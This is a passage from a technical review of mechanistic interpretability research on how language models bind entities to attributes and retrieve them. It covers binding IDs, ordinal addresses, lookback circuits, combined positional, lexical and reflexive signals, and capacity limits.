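The relation between labels and model size is also complicated. On the ABA/ABB task with 50 tokens, a twelve-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0 when it first reached high accuracy, and it developed labels only after about six times as much training. A two-layer transformer already had a flip rate of 96 percent when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb think the smaller model was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. Feng and Steinhardt found that tags grow clearer with scale in language models trained on ordinary text, but this may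 not hold for networks in general.

### What two or three facts can show

Feng and Steinhardt found strong evidence that LLaMA-30b can recombine parts of facts, though it is unclear how far this extends beyond the kind of prompts they used. The model attached a country from one prompt to a person in another, and it reversed its answers when the researchers swapped two countries' tags. Storing "Bob-in-Thailand" as a single unit would not explain either result.

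With only two facts, a model could produce the reversal in the table by merely marking one fact as different from the other, without a general system of tags. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments with three facts rule out a two-way mark, because when they shifted all the tags around in a circle, the answers changed to match. Three is still a small number, though it was close to the limit for some models of the time. By Ravulapalli and Chadha's measure, Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters lose track at between 3 and 6 pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested newer models with up to 20 facts and found that methods that explain short lists explain the middle of long ones poorly.

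Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object that the questions in the earlier work were only about the last item in each fact, which is true of the capital-city prompts but not of all the others. For "The square is green", the question gives the colour and asks for the shape, which comes first. Some questions in the three-term experiment also ask for the name at the start of the statement.

The three-term experiment has a different weakness. Feng and Steinhardt introduce it with four statements, which give hobbies for Carol from Italy, Samuel from Italy, Carol from Japan and Samuel from Japan. The model needs both the name and the country to find the hobby. But the tests they report hold one term constant, for example by making everyone Italian, so the model only has to link the other two. The experiment therefore does not test the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed with John, Mary, Bill and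 Sally, where the parts of several facts overlap and the model must keep track of which parts belong together.

A simple system of tags should have trouble when facts overlap. *Slot Machines* includes prompts like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." and asks what Bob prepares. Suppose tags stand for people, with tag 1 for Alice and tag 2 for Bob. Food and drinks each go with both people, so their activations are *f*(food) + *b*(1) + *b*(2) and *f*(drinks) + *b*(1) + *b*(2). The tags are identical, so they can't distinguish what Bob prepares from what he consumes. If each of the four facts has its own tag instead, "food" has to carry two tags, and the model has to be able to use either.

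Large models such as Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o did poorly on these prompts, as expected if each token could hold only one usable tag. The newer models that succeed may have richer tags or may work differently, but nobody has yet swapped tags inside them to find out.

In every fixed template, the person mentioned first goes with the attribute mentioned first, even in the reordered version with "respectively". Matching by abstract tag and matching by order of mention would therefore give the same answers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) argues that Feng and Steinhardt overlooked ordering information in the activations that itself affects which attribute the model picks.

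## The view that facts are found by order of mention

The tags that link "Bob" to "Thailand" could be arbitrary as long as they match, but a more specific view is that each tag is a number giving the fact's place in the order of mention. On this view, Alice and France carry "first", Bob and Thailand carry "second", and the model turns "Where does Bob live?" into something like "read the second fact", after which it no longer needs the name. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* calls this number an Ordering ID.

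The two views make the same predictions for Feng and Steinhardt's swaps, but the order-of-mention view makes three more. The model's representation of "second" should be similar in a prompt about countries and one about food, the representations of the numbers should form a sequence, and reversing the order of two facts should exchange their numbers even though the names and countries stay the same.

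### Counting facts instead of tokens

Feng and Steinhardt found that answers barely change when people or countries swap token positions. This is compatible with the view that facts are found by order of mention, because order of mention is different from token position. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of a prompt shifts every later word by several tokens, but the second fact is still second. Feng and Steinhardt also moved the activations after the model had computed them, so an ordinal number stored there would have moved too.

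*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* separates order of mention from token position. The prompts list seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and end with "Box Z contains the". The researchers recorded Llama2-7B's activations at the box's letter in that last phrase and looked for the directions along which they varied most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned. When the researchers put filler of different lengths before the list, a box's place along this direction still correlated strongly with its order and hardly at all with the amount of filler.

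They then moved the activation for the first box along the direction in equal steps:

*x*\* = *x* + α*B*ᵀ(*Bx* + β*v*),

where *B* projects onto the ordering subspace, *v* is the size of a step, β is the number of steps and α scales the edit. The model began to give the contents of later boxes, as in this example.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place in the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
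| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The model repeated the map and skipped the coat. According to the researchers, this happened because each place occupies a stretch of the line, so a fixed step can fall short or overshoot. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that tags lie in a continuous space. The ordering direction also appeared in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

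The researchers also wrote prompts that mention the same objects and boxes without relating them, such as "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around". The order values of an object and its neighbouring box were almost as strongly correlated as before. So the direction tracks order of mention whether or not the prompt relates them, and the model must represent the relation itself in some other way. The researchers examined only activations in the question, so their experiments can't show how the model uses order when it stores the facts.

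A single number is not enough when each entity has several attributes. For such prompts, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found two numbers at each attribute, one for the order of its entity and one for the order of its relation, like the row and column numbers of a cell in a grid.

### The attention heads that carry the order

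Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the parts of LLaMA-7B that solve the box task. They replaced what one attention head passes to another with activations from a scrambled prompt, and kept the connections whose loss did most damage to the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained, in four groups that work in this order:

1. Five "structure reader" heads act where the box's letter first appears and gather information about its part of the list.
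2. Twenty "position detector" heads act at the same letter in the question and pick that information up.
3. Seven "position transmitter" heads carry it to the last token.
4. Forty "value fetcher" heads use it to attend to the right object and copy it.

When the outputs of all other heads were set to their averages, these 72 heads gave the right object 66 percent of the time, the same as the whole model. Random sets of 72 heads scored zero.

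Prakash and colleagues used pairs of prompts to find out what the heads pass on. In one pair, the base lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box, while the source lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third. Heads that carry a place in the list should make the model answer "cross", which is wrong for the base and absent from the source. Most of the position detectors (14 of 20) and transmitters (5 of 7) carried this positional information. All the value fetchers carried the object itself. It remains unclear what the structure readers do, apart from where they attend.

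The researchers also changed the source lists to find out what kind of position the transmitter heads encode, and measured how often the model still chose the object at the original position. It did so 34 to 38 percent of the time, where chance is 14 percent, when they added random text at the start or end, or extra words between an object and its box. The rate fell to 25 percent when they added an item at the start of the list, to 20 percent when they mentioned three more boxes without describing their contents, and to 18 percent when the sentence in question was a denial ("the wheel is not in Box G"). Prakash and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model counts pairings of objects and boxes and also tracks the kind of each pairing. The drop caused by the extra boxes suggests that it may count boxes too.

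The mechanism remained after further training. Vicuna-7B is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on conversations. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, which raised accuracy on the box task from 66 to 82 percent. The original 72 heads alone recovered 97 percent of Vicuna's accuracy and 88 to 89 percent of the arithmetic models' accuracy. Goat's own circuit is larger, with 175 heads, and includes 54 of the original 72. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of value fetcher heads from the arithmetic models into LLaMA-7B, this alone raised its accuracy to match theirs. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the existing mechanism without replacing it, though the evidence comes from one task and one family of small models.

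The circuit is probably incomplete. Removing the value fetchers from the whole model left 19 percent accuracy, while removing them from the isolated circuit left none, so other heads must be able to partly replace them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object that order alone only loosely predicts behaviour on lists of seven items, both in this study and in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*.

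### How a lookback works

The box circuit brings a place in the list, such as "third", to the last token, and attention must then get from that place to the right word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for this called a lookback. Because the question comes after the facts, the model first stores useful information (the payload) at certain tokens, together with a reference for finding it (the address). Once the model reads the question, it puts a copy of the reference (the pointer) at a later token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to the later token. The pointer and address need not be identical, as long as they match as query and key.

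Their stories are very short. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" According to their account, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers it as follows:

1. It marks Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee get the corresponding marks for "second". The marks on characters and objects take effect in layers 20 to 34.
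2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of "first character" and "first object" as an address, with "first drink" as the payload. At "coffee" it does the same with the second set. This information is in place in layers 33 to 38.
3. In the question, "Bob" and "bottle" pick up their marks again, and copies of these move to the last token as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "beer", and attention brings back the payload, which is "first drink" and not yet the word "beer". The last token holds this in layers 34 to 52.
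5. "First drink" now acts as a pointer of its own. It matches the mark at "beer", and between layers 52 and 56 a second lookback fetches the word.

An address has two parts, the character and the object, and both must match. If the question is what Bob believes the *cup* contains, the pointer is "first character, second object". That fits neither drink, and the right answer is indeed "unknown".

The best evidence is for the last two steps. In one example, the answer to the base story is coffee, the second drink. The source story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the state of the last token from the source story to the base story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model output "tea", so by then the state contained the word. When they copied it at layers 34 to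 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the base story. At those layers, the state must have specified "first" without specifying tea.

Prakash and colleagues also tested the stored facts. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those for the same words in a story with the two sentences in reverse order. This changed the marks on the words but not the words themselves, and the model switched to the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Changing the marks on the characters and objects also switched the answer, but only if the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, as when Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags on both sides.

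Each experiment used only 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model already answered correctly. With two characters, "first" and "second" could be any two distinct marks and need not encode order, though Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern with three characters. Prakash and colleagues also found similar steps at similar depths for BigToM, a set of more varied stories about belief, but the marks occupied different subspaces. The model may use the same procedure for both kinds of story but represent "first" with a different vector in each.

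### One address for every prompt

Whether "first" is the same vector across prompts is the main concern of Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. The experiments concentrate on the query state. The hypothesis is that at some middle layer

*h*(*C*, *q*) = *c*_C + *a*_p + ε.

Here *h* is the query state for question *q* about prompt *C*, and *p* is the order of mention of the fact that *q* asks about. The context offset *c*_C is the part of *h* shared by all questions about the same prompt. The "fact address" *a*_p is the same for the *p*-th fact of every prompt, and ε is a small error. On this view, later layers also answer with whatever the prompt states at that address.

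If this is right, switching from a question about fact *p* to one about fact *p*′ in the same prompt should always change the state by *a*_p′ − *a*_p, since the offset cancels. Zhou averages this change over many prompts and calls the result the ordinal vector:

*v*(*p* → *p*′) = E[*h*(*C*, question about *p*′) − *h*(*C*, question about *p*)].

It is a mean intervention like those on binding IDs, but it acts on the question rather than the stored facts. The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

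The simplest test uses two facts, such as "Ruby eats the tuna. Simon eats the guava." Switching the question from Ruby to Simon changed the state in nearly the same direction as for other pairs of names, with average cosines of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and −1 the opposite.) When Zhou swapped the order of the facts and kept the questions, the direction reversed, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. It should have stayed the same if the state mainly encoded the name in the question. Eleven other models also gave negative values, the weakest being −0.44 in the base version of Gemma-3-4B.

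In all these prompts the second name belongs to the second fact, so a model could also pass by counting names instead of facts. Zhou therefore used prompts in which one fact has two subjects, such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. The query state was closer to the address for the fact's place than to the address for the name's place in 99.2 percent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 percent in both Gemma and Llama. Edits also supported this result. An ordinal vector that started from the fact's place could redirect the model, while one that started from the name's place never produced the predicted answer.

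This is good evidence against counting names, but weaker evidence for counting facts. Each fact in the test has exactly one food, so the second fact always contains the second food. A prompt in which Alice eats both an apple and a pear would distinguish counting facts from counting foods.

### Moving an address to a new prompt

Zhou tested the edits on lists of four facts with new names and foods. Suppose a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." If the question is about Petra and the experimenter adds *v*(1 → 2) once, the model should answer "amaranth". The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer in this and related tests. To get the ceiling, Zhou replaced the query state with the one the model forms when the same list is followed by the other question (here, about Freya). The result is the most that an edit at this one place could be expected to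 achieve.

| Predicted answers (%) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lists, ordinal vector | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| New lists, random direction | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| New lists, ceiling | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Two-subject facts, vector chosen by order of facts | 65.3 | 34.0 | 12.1 |
| Two-subject facts, vector chosen by order of names | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Paragraphs, ordinal vector | 44.5 | 42.4 | 14.0 |
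| Paragraphs, ceiling | 92.8 | 96.3 | 83.1 |

The food in the answer always came from the new prompt, about which the vector contained no information. The vector also depends on the model having read some facts. Vectors that Zhou computed from the questions alone never worked, and those computed from a bare list of the names worked in at most 3.9 percent of cases. For five other relations, such as owning animals and visiting cities, a rescaled vector measured on sentences about eating did about as well as vectors measured on those relations themselves.

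Zhou also tested token distance by editing. Zhou gave some facts long openings, or put filler between them, so that order and distance indicated different facts. The vector selected the fact with the right order more often than the one at the usual distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations with filler length, because it shows which quantity changes the answer.

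Replacing the whole query state with one from another prompt redirected the model in 80.9, 72.0 and 51.3 percent of cases. The model almost always answered with a food from the receiving prompt, so at this depth the inserted state specified which fact to read but contained little information about the corresponding fact in the other prompt.

The query state depends on the fact's order only in a middle band of layers. Before that it depends on the name in the question, and afterward on the answer. In Gemma, the ordinal vector worked in 44.3 percent of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23. Transplanting the state at late layers sometimes produced mixed answers. For example, Gemma answered "baked apple crumble" to a prompt about apple crumble after receiving the state from a prompt whose answer was "baked trout".

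### Crowding in longer lists

If every prompt uses the same addresses, the changes between questions about four facts should lie in a three-dimensional space, because four points span at most three dimensions. Zhou estimated this space from one set of prompts and tested it on another. It contained 69, 33 and 52 percent of the squared length of the changes in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The best possible three-dimensional space would have contained 70, 41 and 60 percent, and a random one about 0.1 percent. The ordinal vectors from the first fact to the second and from the second to the third also add up to nearly the same vector as the one from the first to the third, with cosines of at least 0.97.

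The addresses are unevenly spaced. In lists of eight facts, the gap between the last two addresses was 44 percent of the gap between the first two in Qwen, 13 percent in Gemma and 25 percent in Llama. This matters if the model reads whichever address is closest to its query state. Let *d* be the distance from the target address to its nearest neighbour, and suppose the error ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. An edit can then reach the right fact with probability at most

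Φ(*d* / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Crowded addresses should be harder to hit, and they were. Distance to the nearest neighbour explained 82 percent of the variation in success within models. In Qwen the edit reached the first fact in 82 to 95 percent of cases, whatever the length of the list, but its overall success fell from 75.6 percent with four facts to 33.7 percent with eight.

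Zhou compares this with human memory for lists, which also favours the first item, and suggests that crowding may help explain why models are worse at finding things in the middle of long texts. The comparison seems safer than the explanation. The ceiling stayed high at every length, so a model's own state for the question still led it to the right fact where the average vector from other prompts failed. Crowding explains errors that the experimenter introduced and may also cause errors that models make on their own, but these lists were too easy to show this.

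A fact's address does not depend on how many facts follow it. When Zhou cut later facts from the prompt, the direction from the first address to each remaining one hardly changed (median cosine 0.99). A model that reads from left to right would need something like this, since it has no information about how many facts are left.

### From names to order during training

OLMo-2-7B is a language model whose developers released copies saved during training. Zhou repeated the two-fact reversal test on ten of them, from one trained on 5 billion tokens of text to the finished model.

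| Training text (tokens) | Cosine after reversing the facts | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 17 billion | 0.25 | 24.9 |
| 42 billion | −0.61 | 50.0 |
| 210 billion | −0.74 | 67.4 |
| 3.9 trillion | −0.59 | 89.2 |
| Finished model | −0.78 | 92.4 |

At 5 billion tokens, the change in the query state between two questions depended on the names, not on the order of the facts. By 42 billion it followed the order, though the model still got half of the four-fact questions wrong. At 5 billion tokens the model could answer almost nothing, so it had no working method based on names to give up. The early query state probably just reflects the words of the question, with the order appearing once the model starts to connect the question with the facts.

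Transfer changed less steadily during training. At the layer that Zhou tracked, the ordinal vector's success rose to 50.1 percent at 210 billion tokens, fell to 14.6 percent at 3.9 trillion and recovered to 33.1 percent in the finished model, partly because the layers where the address is shared kept changing. The model's answers improved throughout, so it does not need a strong shared address at any one layer to answer well.

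### What an address leaves open

An address determines where the model looks, but the model may not have stored a fact there as a unit. Zhou defines what lies at an address as a triple, such as (Bob, eats, pear), but takes that triple from the text of the prompt and never looks for it in the activations. The edits would work equally well if the model had stored the triple as an indivisible unit, or if "Bob" and "pear" were separate pieces, each marked "second". They might even work if the model had only a numbered list of foods and a way of getting from a name to a number. By the three tests for composability, the edits show that the ordinal vector can point a model at another fact, but they do not isolate or recombine the parts of a fact.

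The lookback experiments address this point better because they change activations at the stored facts. Exchanging the marks at "beer" and "coffee" while keeping the words is a form of recombination, which should be impossible if each fact is a sealed unit. However, those stories have two or three facts in a fixed format. Nobody has yet combined the two methods by checking whether Zhou's addresses match marks at the stored facts in the same model. The numbered but unrelated objects and boxes are another reason for caution. If the model numbers things that no sentence connects, finding a number on "pear" does not prove that it has bound the pear to anyone.

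The other difficulty is that the shared address works unevenly across models. Zhou's best result was 84.1 percent, for Qwen2.5-7B. Success did not rise with size in the Qwen2.5 family (44.4 percent at 14 billion parameters and 55.1 at 32 billion), and the newer Qwen3-8B reached 34.6. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 36.2 percent against a ceiling of 91.9. The high ceiling means that the query state at that layer does determine Llama's answer, so most of the information that determines it must be missing from the average over other prompts. In slightly later layers of Llama, whole transplanted states still redirected the answer in 30 to 36 percent of cases, while the ordinal vector worked in fewer than 1 percent. Those layers apparently still contain the information, in a form that varies with the prompt.

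Success also fell when Zhou wrote the four facts as a paragraph, with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between them ("For lunch, Petra had the buckwheat"). It was 44.5 percent in Qwen and 14.0 percent in Llama, compared with 80.5 and 29.3 percent for the same facts as lists. The address shared with lists is still present in paragraphs but accounts for less of the query state. Separate addresses for paragraphs don't explain the drop, since vectors measured on paragraphs did slightly worse on paragraphs than vectors measured on lists. Even for plain lists, the four addresses explain only 29 percent of the variation between questions in Gemma, partly because the state at that layer already contains some of the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute part of what order doesn't explain to two other signals, one that carries the entity named in the question and one that points directly to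 the answer.

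## The view that several retrieval signals work together

Order of mention predicts a model's answers well in short lists and poorly in long ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models compensate by using two other signals. On this view, the model adds up several signals, some precise and some vague, and gives the answer with the most support. It doesn't rely on a single tag or number to link Bob to Thailand.

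### Three routes to an answer

The three mechanisms differ in what the query state holds just before the model retrieves the answer. For example, a model might receive the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?"

- Under the positional mechanism, the state holds "fourth", and the model returns the item from the fourth fact. (Positional here means order of mention, not token position.)
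- Under the lexical mechanism, it holds "Tim", and the model returns the item from whichever fact contains Tim.
- Under the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer to "tea" itself, and the model returns "tea" if that word is in the prompt.

The lexical mechanism can't answer a question such as "Who loves tea?", because attention can't copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim". On this account, the model instead copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" while it processes the facts, before it reaches the question. Attention then copies the pointer to the "tea" in the question, and from there to the last token. The last token uses the pointer to attend to "Tim" and retrieve the name.

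Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B by blocking attention between chosen tokens. For questions about the earlier item in a fact, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier copy and to the token after that copy. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 alone reduced accuracy to 6 percent. For questions about the later item, they blocked attention from the word in the question to every entity in the list, at every layer, and accuracy was still 90 percent. This makes sense if the lexical signal is the word in the question itself, which the model doesn't need to fetch from anywhere. It also suggests that the model can usually answer these questions from the lexical signal alone, because there is no obvious way for information about the word's position in the list to reach a word that is cut off from the list.

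### One swap with three predictions

In ordinary use, all three signals lead to the same answer, so the researchers swapped the query state between two prompts chosen to make the signals lead to different answers. The base prompt is the one about Tim. The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

| Signal | What the copied state holds | Matching fact in the base prompt | Answer |
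|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | second | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None (the swap has no effect) | | Tim loves tea | tea |

In the reflexive row, "pie" is also the right answer to the source question, so the model might say "pie" because the copied state already contains the finished answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that Ann loves cod, which the base prompt never mentions. The model should then say "cod" if the copied state contains the finished answer, but not if it contains a pointer, because the base prompt has no "cod" to point to.

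In Gemma-2-2B, on questions about the item that comes first in its fact, copying the earlier state did not make the model answer with the word missing from the prompt, but copying the state one layer later did. The later result shows that nothing in the model blocks words that are absent from the prompt, so the earlier state must hold a pointer and not the answer. The pointer can't be only a location, because "pie" is in the second fact of the source prompt and the third fact of the base prompt, and the model still finds it. The pointer must therefore identify the word in a form that the model can't output.

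### Lists of twenty facts

The main experiments tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 facts. All nine models did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks, which also covered topics such as laboratory experiments, transport and Python dictionaries.

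The positional signal controlled the answer almost completely when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. The lexical and reflexive signals accounted for much of the rest, and their shares depended on which item the question asked for. In "John performed rock music on the piano", the model relied on the reflexive signal when asked for John, the lexical signal when asked for the piano, and both when asked for rock music.

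Many of the answers about facts in the middle matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from facts close to the one that the positional signal indicated, and they became rarer with distance. The signal is apparently approximate, indicating "around tenth" rather than exactly "tenth", which fits the crowding of addresses that Zhou found. Classifiers trained on the activations similarly separated the first and last facts easily but mixed up those in the middle.

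Longer lists are also longer texts, so length alone might blur the signal. To test this, the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to the length of the list of 20, and the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists. The blurring therefore depends mainly on the number of facts. This also helps to explain why the binding-ID experiments gave such clean results. They used two or three facts each, so nearly every fact was first or last.

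### Adding up the signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a small causal model that predicts how much support each fact gets after a swap. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to facts *p*, *l* and *r*, the score of the item in fact *i* is

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos · N(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)²) + *w*_lex(*l*) · 1[*i* = *l*] + *w*_ref(*r*) · 1[*i* = *r*].

N is a bell curve centred on fact *p*. Its width σ(*p*) is a quadratic function of that fact's position in the list, so the curve can be narrow at the ends and wide in the middle. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one fact, by a weight that depends on that fact's position. With 20 facts, this gives 44 adjustable parameters. The researchers fitted them to 70 percent of a set of 8,000 probability distributions, one for each combination of *p*, *l* and *r*, and kept the rest for validation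 and testing.

They scored the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on the musicians task.

| Version of the causal model | Asks for first item | Asks for middle item | Asks for last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, positional signal exact | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
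| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred positional signal only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact positional signal only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every fact | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's headline figure of 95 percent agreement is the average of the top row. It is not the share of answers that the causal model gets right, and a guess that treats all facts alike already scores about 0.5 on this scale. The comparison with the "prevailing view", which is the exact positional signal alone, is a little harsh because that version puts all its probability on one fact and is penalized heavily for every near miss. If the positional signal is spread over nearby positions, order of mention alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84. The full causal model is still clearly better, and the drops without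 the lexical or reflexive signal occur where they would be expected from the account of left-to-right attention.

Each of the 8,000 distributions is an average over 150 swaps. A wide hump in the average could mean that the positional signal is vague in every run, or that it is sharp in every run but often off by one or two facts. The equation fits equally well in either case. It also has no term for interactions between signals, though this omission evidently reduces its accuracy only slightly. Some interactions did appear in the experiments. A lexical signal close to the positional one grew stronger and weakened the positional one, while a lexical signal close to the reflexive one grew weaker.

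The swaps create conflicts that ordinary prompts don't contain. When the researchers made the positional signal point to the same answer as one of the other signals, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that answer. The blur in the middle of the list should therefore matter much less in normal use than the 20 percent figure suggests.

To test longer text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between facts, for a total of about 10,000. The pattern persisted until the text was roughly ten times longer. Beyond that, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, apart from the first fact. They suggest that this could be why models often miss information in the middle of long documents. That is plausible, but the filler consisted of sentences like "this is a known fact", which contain nothing to keep track of. Real documents are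 full of other facts, which probably make retrieval harder.

### Separate channels in the same attention heads

If the signals really add up, it should be possible to find them separately inside attention. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, with nine objects in nine boxes. They compared query-key products for keys that match the query in one respect with those for keys that don't:

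Δ*C* = E[*q k*ᵀ | match] − E[*q k*ᵀ | no match].

To isolate order, they shuffled the list but kept the object in the question the same. To isolate the lexical signal, they copied each prompt and replaced the object asked about, changing "jam" to "pen", for example, in both the list and the question. The main directions in Δ*C* show which parts of the query and key carry the signal. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and the lexical signal nine or ten.

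They then swapped these parts between the key of the right box and the key of a wrong one. Swapping only the order part or only the lexical part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. These results are good but incomplete support for the additive picture. They come from the attention scores themselves rather than a fitted curve, but the researchers did not look for the reflexive signal, and the order and lexical parts did not account for all of each attention score.

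### The mixture varies with the design of the model

All nine models in the original study use rotary position embedding in every layer. Many newer models vary it between layers, for example by leaving it out of the layers whose attention spans the whole prompt. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of swap on 22 models, 13 that use rotary embedding uniformly and nine that vary it. The table gives the percentage of answers for some of these models, pooled over all ten tasks.

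| Model | Rotary embedding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | uniform | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | uniform | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | uniform | 22.5 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 43.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | mixed | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-2B | mixed | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
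| Gemma-4-12B | mixed | 12.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 40.3 |

The positional signal had the largest share of the three in every uniform model and in none of the mixed ones. The difference is tiny for some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B. If the answers in the "other" column are near misses by position, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, the table also understates the positional signal in the models where that column is large.

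The stronger evidence comes from three versions of one small model with the same training settings. Restricting some layers to nearby text did not make the model rely less on position, but combining that restriction with removing rotary embedding from the layers that span the whole prompt did. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.14 with both changes, compared with 0.30 in the version with uniform rotary embedding. The accuracy of a linear probe for a fact's place in the list fell from 95 to 83 percent, while that of a probe for the object stayed at 99 percent. Enouen and Galhotra infer that layers restricted to nearby text can't easily count facts across a long list, so training favours the other signals.

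This affects how well the model keeps similar facts apart. In one test, a long text contained four numbers, each with a four-word label, and the model had to find the number for one label. When the labels shared two words, the version with uniform rotary embedding was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the version without it in the wide layers. When the task was to return every number under one label, the uniform version scored 35 percent and the other 81 percent. Searching by content is good at gathering related material but bad at telling similar items apart. The mixture of signals can't fully explain the results, though, because the version with nearby-text layers and rotary embedding throughout had a mixture at least as positional as the uniform version's and still did worse on similar labels, at 75 percent.

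### How many facts stay distinct

None of this gives the number of facts a model can handle. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured that directly with their lists of entity-task pairs, each followed by a question about one entity. For models up to 3 billion parameters they fitted full recall curves and found *K*₅₀, the number of pairs at which recall reaches the midpoint between its single-pair level and chance. It grew with the number of parameters *N* as

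*K*₅₀ = *c N*^0.82,

so doubling a model's size multiplies *K*₅₀ by about 1.8. The fit covers 11 models and explains 73 percent of the variance (*R*² = 0.73). The exponent is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.25 that rests on only four model families.

Their coarser test, the source of the medians of 3 and 16 pairs given earlier, covered 29 models up to 12 billion parameters and gave limits from 3 to 24 pairs. Three models reached 24, the most the test could measure. Model size did not reliably predict the limit. In the Qwen2.5 family, the limit was 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters, 10 at 1.5 billion, at least 24 at 3 billion and 16 at 7 billion. Instruction training did not change the limit in OLMo-2, which was 16 pairs at every stage.

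Ravulapalli and Chadha note several limits of their study. They found the power law after looking at the data and want a preregistered replication. The models differ in training data, architecture and age, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. Adding pairs also makes the prompt longer, and the power law does not separate the two effects. The two tests give different results for GPT-2, which holds fewer than three pairs in one and fails with a single pair in the other.

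The midpoint is also a lenient standard, because a model at *K*₅₀ gets only about half the questions right. Many uses need several facts at once. If a model recalls each of ten facts 95 percent of the time, the chance that it recalls all ten could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, depending on how often the errors occur together.

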